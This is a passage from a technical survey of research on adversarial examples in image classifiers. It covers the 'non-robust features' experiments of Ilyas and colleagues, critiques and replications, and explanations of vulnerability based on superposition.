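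Ilyas and colleagues also checked which rule the CIFAR-10 classifier had followed. They gave the unmodified test pictures the shifted labels, so that a classifier following the visible rule would score well. The classifier matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of pictures and the true labels on 43.7%, so it followed the fragile patterns more than twice as often as the visible rule. It gave some other answer on the remaining 40%.

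A further control rules out the possibility that the visible rule is simply hard to learn. The researchers rebuilt the shifted set by running PGD against an adversarially trained classifier. Small changes rarely alter that classifier's answer, so PGD adds few predictive patterns to the pictures. Without the fragile patterns, a network trained on this version learned the visible rule well, agreeing with the shifted labels on 65.5% of test pictures and with the true labels on only 5.8%, which is below chance. The same control applied to the random-target set gave 25.2% agreement with the true labels, which is above chance and fits the suspicion that some robust features leak.

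In the talk *Are All Features Created Equal?*, Mądry presented the simplest case, with only two classes. Each CIFAR-10 image of a dog was changed invisibly to look more like a cat to a classifier and then labelled "cat", while cat images were changed and labelled the opposite way. A classifier trained on these images told unaltered dogs from cats 78% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, although the animal visible in each training image did not match its label.

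Researchers had reused the CIFAR-10 test pictures for a decade, which can make methods look better than they are. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures that other researchers had collected to check for this. The random-target classifier scored 55% and the shifted-target classifier 44%. Both scores were higher than expected from the classifiers' CIFAR-10 results, based on how earlier models had done on the two test sets.

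### Why the same change fools different networks

If fragile patterns are properties of the data, separately trained networks should tend to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses them for one network should reverse them for another. That would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues derived a testable prediction from this idea.

Researchers trained networks of five designs (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50) on the shifted set, which had been made by running PGD against a ResNet-50. They measured how accurately each network labelled unaltered pictures, which indicates how readily its design picks up the fragile features that the original ResNet-50 used. They also trained a network of each design on the ordinary pictures and counted how often adversarial examples made against a ResNet-50 fooled it.

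Networks that were more accurate after training on the shifted set were also more susceptible to transferred attacks. Accuracy ranged roughly from 25% to 50%, and transfer success from 60% to 100%. The relationship also held when the researchers counted a transfer as successful only if the second network gave the specific wrong label the attacker wanted.

Five designs is a small sample, and related designs might share flaws as well as features. Shared flaws could explain why attacks transfer between designs, but they would not help a network label unaltered pictures correctly, and the experiment required both transfer and correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues add that a new classifier also learns almost nothing from adversarial examples built not to transfer, and that this result falls on the same trend line.

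### Replications and newer models

Other researchers repeated the experiments within months. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each wrote their own code for the relabelled sets and reproduced the effect. Nakkiran did so for the shifted set with both L-infinity and L2 limits, and Goh for both relabelled sets with an L2 limit. None of the commenters reported a failed attempt, and Nakkiran found that the effect persisted under many changes to the settings.

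In 2026 Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets, almost matching the original 63.3%. With shifted targets they obtained 33.4%, which is ten points below the original shifted-target result but still more than three times chance. Their version of the control set, which looks mislabelled, gave 81.5%. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used random targets on five collections of medical images and also found accuracy well above chance.

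These recent replications confirm the effect on networks much like those used in 2019. Crawford and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, and Mouton and colleagues used another ResNet on 32×32 images. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results at higher resolutions and from vision transformers, newer networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches, but they say both still need to be verified.

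Evidence from larger models is indirect. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, repeatedly started with random noise and changed its pixels until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images vary. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. For a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet collection, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. The result was the same for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, when they changed the pixels until the image closely matched a caption, even one made of random letters.

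So larger models also respond confidently to vast numbers of images in which people see only noise. The experiments with relabelled sets tested whether the patterns that influence a network also predict the labels of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did not test that, and they explain adversarial examples differently, arguing that the region of images a network classifies as "cat" is so large that every other image lies close to it.

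### Limits of the 2019 result

The accuracy figures do not measure how much an ordinary classifier depends on non-robust features. A classifier trained only on such features reaches 63.3%, and one pushed towards robust features by adversarial training reaches 90.8%. These add up to far more than 100% because both kinds of feature often support the same answer. The shifted set does measure which kind a classifier relies on more, but in an artificial situation where every visible cue conflicts with the non-robust features.

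The usefulness of non-robust features also depends on how a network is trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested these features in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture or removing noise from it. Non-robust features had helped greatly in classification but were of little use in these networks, while robust and ordinary features remained useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is compatible with the shifted-set result, since Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with a label, but it makes it harder to regard non-robust features as facts about what cats and trucks look like in general.

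Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on robust features in these other ways were mostly not robust, and suggested that robust features alone may not be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues instead argue that the features a network learns depend on how it processes the data as well as on the data, so a network can still learn fragile features from robustified pictures through ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, when they wrote that some useful features might be learnable only by certain network designs. They also said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

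### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues also argue from these results that no explanation of such a classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Researchers often explain a classifier's answer with a heat map of the pixels that influenced it, or by generating a picture that strongly activates part of the network. Without constraints, both tend to look like noise, so many methods build in a preference, called a prior, for explanations that look sensible to people.

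Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on non-robust features, a prior that favors explanations people can understand hides part of what determined the answer. Suppose a classifier trained on the shifted set, where pictures of dogs were labeled "frog", correctly calls an untouched photograph a dog. An explanation that highlights the ears and muzzle would make sense to a person, but the classifier learned to associate those features with "frog", so something else led it to "dog". An explanation that included the fragile pattern would be faithful to the classifier but would look like static. They conclude that researchers cannot produce explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people "independently from the training of the models themselves". Mądry is blunter in his slides, where he sees "no hope for interpretable models without intervention at training time".

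The experiments support the first half of this argument well, at least for small image benchmarks, where classifiers do use predictive patterns that people overlook. The second half also requires that people could not understand those patterns even with help. Ilyas and colleagues infer this from the features' fragility, calling them "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but they did not test people's understanding. Their limit on pixel changes makes it likely that a viewer will not notice the pattern in a photograph, but the same viewer might understand it if someone enlarged it, isolated it or described it in words.

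## Do adversarial examples come from the data or from faults in the model?

The relabelled training sets showed that some adversarial examples contain patterns that predict the labels of ordinary pictures. They did not show whether all adversarial examples do, or rule out a simpler explanation for part of the result. In August 2019, three months after Ilyas and colleagues released their paper, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on it, each with a reply.

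The same six researchers, with Engstrom as first author, wrote the replies, which describe two possible "worlds". In World 1, a classifier relies on something unrelated to the class of a new picture, such as an accident of its training set, and an attacker exploits that. The adversarial example is then a bug, and less overfitting might remove it. In World 2, the classifier relies on patterns that help it label new pictures correctly, and the attacker reverses them.

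### Do visible features leak into the altered pictures?

Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, asked how much of the random-target result comes from robust feature leakage, in which PGD pushes visible features slightly towards the target class.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with provably robust features taken from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, one per class. An attacker who changes a picture by an L2 distance of 0.25 can change each sum by at most 0.25 times the L2 norm of its weights. Goh trained a new linear classifier on the random-target set, using only these ten numbers for each picture, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

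Goh compared this with a total of 88%, which is the random-target result for Restricted ImageNet. The network trained on the CIFAR-10 version, which Goh used, got 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so the ten sums account for about 13 of the 53 points that the full network gained above chance. Goh called this a weak lower bound, because features from a robust deep network might account for more.

Goh's test gave 6.8% on the shifted-target set, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built that set largely to exclude leakage. The case for non-robust features should therefore rest on the 43.7% from the shifted-target set, not the higher 63.3%.

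### What counts as a non-robust feature?

Critics also questioned the definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what an attack does to any weighted sum of pixels. Suppose a feature multiplies the pixels by weights a, adds up the results, and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the total. Its usefulness under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / σ

The first term is the feature's usefulness without an attack, and the second is how much an attacker can reduce it. For an L2 limit, ‖a‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. For an L-infinity limit, it is the sum of their absolute values. In the worked example with 100 weak numbers, their average has a usefulness of 0.949, weights that add up to 1, and a σ of about 0.316. An attacker who can move each number by 0.6 reduces the average's usefulness to 0.949 − 0.6/0.316, or about −0.95, as before.

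Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the pictures vary as features. Finely detailed patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction was both useful and fragile. Goh had to combine directions to get a feature that was both. One way was to add up all the fragile directions, each with the sign that agrees with the label, much as averaging combined the weak numbers in the worked example.

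The other way was to mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, while the fragile one is pure noise that the attacker can shift by 2. Adding the two and dividing by √2, to keep the variance at 1, gives a mixture with a usefulness of 0.9/√2, or 0.64. Under attack this falls to 0.64 − 2.1/√2, which is about −0.85. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although all of its predictive power comes from the robust feature.

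Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that their experiments rule them out as an explanation. If a classifier used the mixture, an attack on it would reverse only the noise. The robust part would still indicate the original class in the shifted set, so a new classifier trained on that set would fail on ordinary pictures, but the one in their experiments did not.

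Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition of non-robust features "vacuous", because under it every dataset contains them. For any robust feature, we can define a second function that gives the same value on every picture that could occur in the data and the opposite value on all others. The two are equally useful, since usefulness is an average over pictures that occur. But a tiny change can turn an ordinary picture into one that would never occur, which flips the second function's value and makes it non-robust.

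The objection is logically correct. If every dataset contains such features, we learn nothing about CIFAR-10 by finding them there. It is still worth testing whether trained networks learn these features, and the relabelling experiments do so, because a feature can affect the result only if one network uses it and another learns it from the altered pictures. Engstrom and colleagues said they had designed their definitions to describe and predict the experiments, and agreed with Goh that a more precise account of features remained an open problem.

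### Changes that fool only one network

Nakkiran also showed that an attacker who looks for bugs can find them easily. An ordinary PGD attack moves a picture towards the target class in whatever direction lowers the loss, and some of that movement may add real evidence for the class. For example, pictures of planes often have a blue background, so an attack that makes a model classify a dog as a plane might make the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran wanted an attack that leaves out this evidence.

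The method uses extra networks as a filter. Nakkiran trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, along with the one under attack. Each step of the attack lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, target) + average over the ten of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks, fᵢ, on the right one. Adding anything that all the networks use as evidence for "plane" raises the second loss, so the attack avoids it. The remaining changes should be specific to f.

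Nakkiran tested the altered pictures on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-target experiment, training a classifier on the altered pictures and testing it on ordinary ones. The last two columns of the table give the share of its answers that matched the true labels and the share that matched the shifted labels, which a classifier following the visible rule would give.

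| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, filtered | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, filtered | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The filtered attack fools its target almost as often as ordinary PGD does, but almost none of its images fool a new network. A classifier trained on these images learns the visible rule and scores far below chance on the true labels. Nakkiran concluded that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well".

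The figures for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result. Ilyas and colleagues had found that their classifier followed the non-robust features more than twice as often as the visible rule. With Nakkiran's L-infinity attack, the classifier followed the visible rule 40.4% of the time and the non-robust features 23.7%. The experiments differed in network, attack size and number of steps, so we can't tell what caused the difference. Both classifiers beat chance on the true labels, which supports the claim that non-robust features are useful. The claim that networks prefer them to visible features depends more on the set-up.

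Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the experiment. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that fixing the bugs would not be enough, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Readers had understandably thought otherwise, because the paper is titled "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" and its central claim is that vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". The researchers promised to clarify their position in the paper.

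### Faults that come from memorising errors

In a further experiment, Nakkiran removed any plausible fragile pattern from the data. Each picture is either all white or all black, with every pixel at +1 or −1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that averages the pixels can still tell the colours apart after an attacker moves every pixel by up to 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it gave the assigned label for 99.9% of them, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. To reproduce the wrong labels, the network must give opposite answers to nearly identical pictures, so its output has to change steeply between them. When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

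This is a clear case of World 1, because the vulnerability comes from overfitting and careful training removes it. Engstrom and colleagues called it a neat demonstration of what theorists had already proved possible. They added that it supports their view that data matter, because the same network is not vulnerable when trained on the same pictures with correct labels. The example shows that memorising wrong labels can make a network vulnerable, but not how much of the vulnerability of photograph classifiers comes from this.

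### Learning from a model's mistakes

Another commenter, Wallace (2019), argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the relabelled sets work because they pass on information about the network that produced them. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% accuracy on the test pictures. Wallace then ran it on all 50,000 training pictures, kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, and gave each one the wrong label that the network had chosen, without altering the pictures themselves. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these mislabelled pictures got 49.7% of the ordinary test pictures right.

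Wallace also found that the pictures need not come from the same task. A network that read handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy labelled clothing photographs as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing photographs and these labels read 91.0% of handwritten digits correctly, and 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the photographs to match the digits.

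This kind of transfer is called distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Wallace thinks the 2019 experiments were a special case of distillation from wrong answers, and that the adversarial changes were not necessary for learning.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that their original claim was about distilling useful features. They rejected the stronger claim that any large set of pictures labelled by a network is enough to reconstruct the network. Nakkiran's filtered set is good evidence against this stronger claim. Its labels match the attacked network's answers on nearly every picture, yet a classifier trained on the set learned almost nothing about how that network sorts ordinary photographs.

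The labels in the shifted set, unlike Wallace's, did not come from the network, so information from the network could enter only through the small changes to the pixels. If so, as Nakkiran pointed out, someone could make a classifier give chosen wrong answers by making invisible changes to correctly labelled training pictures. In the shifted set, dogs carry invisible frog patterns and the label "frog". Suppose we keep the frog patterns but restore the correct label, "dog". A network trained on these pictures should learn that frog patterns mean "dog", and so classify ordinary frogs as dogs. Nakkiran reasoned from the symmetry between the labels that this would happen as often as the classifier trained on the shifted set was right, 43.7% of the time.

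### Do the features help with anything except labelling?

The comments of 2019 all concerned networks trained to predict labels. Li and colleagues later found that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, and argued that usefulness for labelling alone is a weak standard. An attacker can plant a meaningless mark in all the training pictures of one class, and the mark will predict the label even though it has nothing to do with the objects in the pictures.

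Their methods included filling in missing patches, removing noise, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. They trained networks by each of these methods, and by ordinary classification, on pictures made with the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then froze each network, fitted a simple linear classifier to its activations, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary pictures. A score of 1 means the two accuracies are equal.

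On CIFAR-10, the lowest score among the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. The corresponding figures for ordinary classification alone, from Ilyas and colleagues, differed little from each other, at 0.85 and 0.82. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and where the lowest score for non-robust features was below 0.15. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same design, but they transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels.

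Their conclusion that non-robust features are mere shortcuts needs qualifying, because networks that learn without labels have non-robust features of their own. A contrastive network trained on non-robust features extracted from another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy, while a network that learned from labels reached only 18.7% on the same pictures. So each method seems to pick up different non-robust features, and the score of 0.31 is evidence only that one method's features are of little use to another.

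The separation between methods also depends on the attack. A contrastive network with a linear classifier on top had 78.5% accuracy before any attack. An attack on the standard contrastive loss lowered this only to 70.3%, but a simpler attack, which pushed the altered picture's activations away from the original's, lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction is not absolute.

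Non-robust features are useful only on average, even for labelling. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test pictures on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on these pictures.

### How often does an attack use predictive features?

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but the filtered attack was designed to produce bugs, so we can't use it to estimate how common bugs are in ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues studied that question in January 2026. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a blind spot of one particular network without adding or removing predictive features.

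To separate the two, they trained four more networks identical in design to the attacked one, each from a different random start, and averaged their outputs. If an alteration changes a real predictive feature, the four should respond to it as well. The researchers measured how far the average output moves between the original picture and the altered one, and divided by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes:

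score = distance( original, altered ) / typical distance between the two classes

A score near 1 means the altered picture differs from the original, to the other networks, as much as a real picture of the new class would. A score near 0 means the change barely affects them, so the fault is specific to the attacked network.

Crawford and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they rebuilt Nakkiran's filtered pictures, which have low scores by design, and trained classifiers on them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with shifted targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD. Second, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the filtered ones. In 85.7% of the filtered cases, the attacked network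 went back to the correct answer.

They then ran ordinary PGD against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored every successful attack. The table uses a cutoff of 0.05. Its last two columns are for a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

| L-infinity limit | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: scores below 0.05 | Sharpness-aware: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware: scores below 0.05 |
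|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, about half of the successful attacks at the weakest setting were bugs. At 8/255, a common setting in research, almost none were. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often requires a smaller change to the input than altering a predictive feature does, and that PGD tends to alter predictive features once the permitted change is large enough.

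These shares depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. At 1/255, a cutoff of 0.01 gives 23.1% and a cutoff of 0.10 gives 64.3%, and Crawford and colleagues say that the two types probably lie on a continuous scale. The four comparison networks have the same design and training as the attacked one, so a flaw common to all ResNet-50s would count as a predictive feature. PGD finds almost no bugs at 8/255, but Nakkiran's filtered attack found one for 98.6% of pictures under the same limit, so PGD's result doesn't show that bugs are rare.

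The score also supports Crawford and colleagues' view that a network trained on robustified pictures learns fragile features again. At 8/255, only 6.4% of successful attacks on such a network scored below 0.05, so bugs cannot explain most of its vulnerability to attack.

The sharpness-aware results are the best evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because the method reduces one and leaves the other unchanged. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2% and made the network somewhat harder to fool with very small changes. But the average change needed to alter a predictive feature stayed at an L2 distance of 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. At 5/255, the sharpness-aware network had fewer bugs than the ordinary one, but both had 0.7% accuracy under attack. This fits a 2019 prediction by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarial examples would not go away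 as developers fixed the bugs in their models.

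## Could adversarial examples come from ordinary concepts stored too close together?

A classifier might use only features that people would recognise, such as fur and wheels, and still be easy to fool because it stores them in a way that makes them interfere with one another. This would fit neither of the two worlds that Engstrom and colleagues described, since the weakness would be neither an accident of the training set nor a hidden pattern in the pictures. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of storage in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces the features to overlap.

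### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of a network produces only two numbers per picture, so that every activation is a point on a sheet of paper. The layer has to record three features: fur, wheels and feathers. Each feature gets an arrow on the sheet. Two arrows could be perpendicular, but three cannot all be, so the layer spreads them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), feathers = (−0.5, −0.87)

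To store a picture, the layer multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation and the feature's arrow, which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the two products. The fur arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the wheel and feather arrows. One more unit of fur therefore raises the fur reading by 1 and lowers the wheel and feather readings by 0.5 each, even though the wheels and feathers in the picture haven't changed. This side effect is called interference.

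| In the picture | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Feathers reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks replace negative readings with zero, an operation called a ReLU. This fully corrects the first row. But in the second row, fur and wheels both come out at half strength, and in the third the arrows cancel, so a picture containing every feature gives the same readings as an empty one. The arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning most are absent from most pictures.

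Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

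### How small pushes add up

An attacker gains little from three features but much more from a hundred. If 100 arrows are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the dot product of any two is typically about 0.2, positive or negative. To raise the fur reading without adding any fur, an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, up if its overlap with fur is positive and down if it is negative. Each change raises the fur reading by only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, but together they raise it by 0.99, about as much as one unit of real fur.

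The L2 norm of the whole change is 0.05 × √99, or about 0.5. If the attacker had applied a change of that size to fur alone, the reading would have risen by only 0.5. If the 99 changes had random signs, they would have moved it by about 0.1. A network can filter out random interference by subtracting a constant, say 0.3, from every reading before the ReLU. This removes the 0.1 from random signs but leaves 0.69 of the attack's 0.99.

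For n features spread evenly over m dimensions, the best attack moves a reading √(n/m) times as far as it could if every feature had its own dimension. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on their small networks with attacks of up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They pointed out that unlimited training data would not help, because overlapping storage is the best solution when features are sparse. The memorised errors that Nakkiran studied, by contrast, disappeared when training stopped early. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

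### Varying the overlap

Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further, arguing in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause. They trained 30 networks to represent 100 features with 20 numbers, as in the example above, on data in which each feature was present anywhere from 100% to 10% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. With a more common gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the arrows seems to matter as well as their number.

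Gorton and Lewis then trained the same networks on an even mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Changing how often features occur is an indirect way to change overlap. A network that has learned more features also gives an attacker more features to work with, and that alone might make it easier to fool. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied overlap and the number of features separately in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first released in October 2025 under another title). Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The researchers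 could therefore recompute the correct class after an attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class did not. The network compresses the input into m numbers and then scores k classes. If k is larger than m, the arrows for the classes must overlap. The table gives accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension (k/m) rises.

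| Dimensions | One class each | Two classes each | Three classes each | Four classes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes cannot explain this pattern. A network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% accuracy under attack, while one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

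Stevinson and colleagues also derived the most damaging change. If E is the matrix that turns the input x into the activation, and w is the arrow for a class, the change is proportional to

Eᵀ( w_target − w_source )

The changes that PGD found pointed in almost exactly this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula holds for any network that only multiplies and adds, whether or not its features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The comparison in the table is better evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability.

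### Overlap in real image classifiers

Nobody can directly count the features a full-sized classifier stores, so Gorton and Lewis instead measured how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a classifier's activations. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and it should be less accurate when more features are crowded together. With the same number of entries per picture, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

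Attacked pictures also switched on more dictionary entries than ordinary ones. Under PGD, the average rose from 126 to 351 in the last stage of the network, but only from 36 to 40 near the input. We would expect this if an attack nudges many overlapping features at once, but an autoencoder may also use more entries for any activation unlike those it was trained on. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so their evidence there covers only the effect of robustness on superposition, not the reverse.

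Stevinson and colleagues could vary how much the directions for different classes overlapped, but only in the last step, by adding a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the final scores in vision transformers and other classifiers. In one example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in line with how the directions for those classes overlapped. Across attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation between the overlaps and the attack's effects on classes that were neither the original nor the target was 0.89 when m was 2 and 0.16 when m was 10. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, had a similar effect without a bottleneck, reducing the activations' effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

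So overlap shapes what an attack does to the other classes. It had much less effect on whether the attack succeeds:

| Bottleneck on CIFAR-10 | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 10 dimensions | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The attack made the classifier with the most overlap get 80% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with about 85% for the classifier with the least. Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures fell as the bottleneck narrowed, but accuracy under attack stayed roughly flat, which Stevinson and colleagues cite as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a result of compressing the network. However, removing most of the overlap between classes in the last step did not make the classifier robust. Overlap in earlier layers may be responsible, though researchers would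 first have to identify the features there to check. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Do robust networks store fewer features?

If overlap causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in their small networks, although removing superposition completely took attacks of 80% of the input's size. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less regular pattern in image classifiers. They also fitted sparse autoencoders, and computed each dictionary entry's share p of the total activation. Their count of effective features is

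F = exp( −Σ p · log p )

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

When the task had two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it mostly lowered the number, by up to 60%, unless the network was wide. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't.

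This contradicts the simple claim that robust networks always have less superposition. It doesn't rule out interference, because a network could store more features and arrange them so that they interfere with one another less. The researchers acknowledge that the count also depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the features. Shi and colleagues reviewed these studies in September 2026 and concluded that controlled examples link overlap to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary.

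Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two explanations in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. The network again represented 100 features with 20 numbers, but Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and labeled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labeled them non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training made it drop none at the two highest levels.

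The set-up made this outcome very likely. Elimadi limited the attack to 10% of the average input's size, or about 1, and none of the 70 small features could exceed 0.2, so an attacker could swamp any of them. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, and the experiment cannot show whether the fragile patterns in photographs behave the same way.

### Transfer and the shifted-target result

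An attack that exploits one network's arrangement of arrows should fool a second network only if that network has a similar arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tend to occur together. When inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When each class was paired with another, the rate was 33%. When the data fixed an order for all the classes, the networks arranged them almost identically, and the rate was 98%. Training on similar data could therefore give separate networks the same weak points, even if the data contains no fragile pattern that predicts the label.

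Real classifiers also develop similar arrangements from run to run, with "cat" close to "dog". But when the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other pictures, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the order of the classes was random in each run. The shared arrangement seems to reflect which classes networks confuse with one another. If so, attacks that rely on it should transfer less well between very accurate classifiers.

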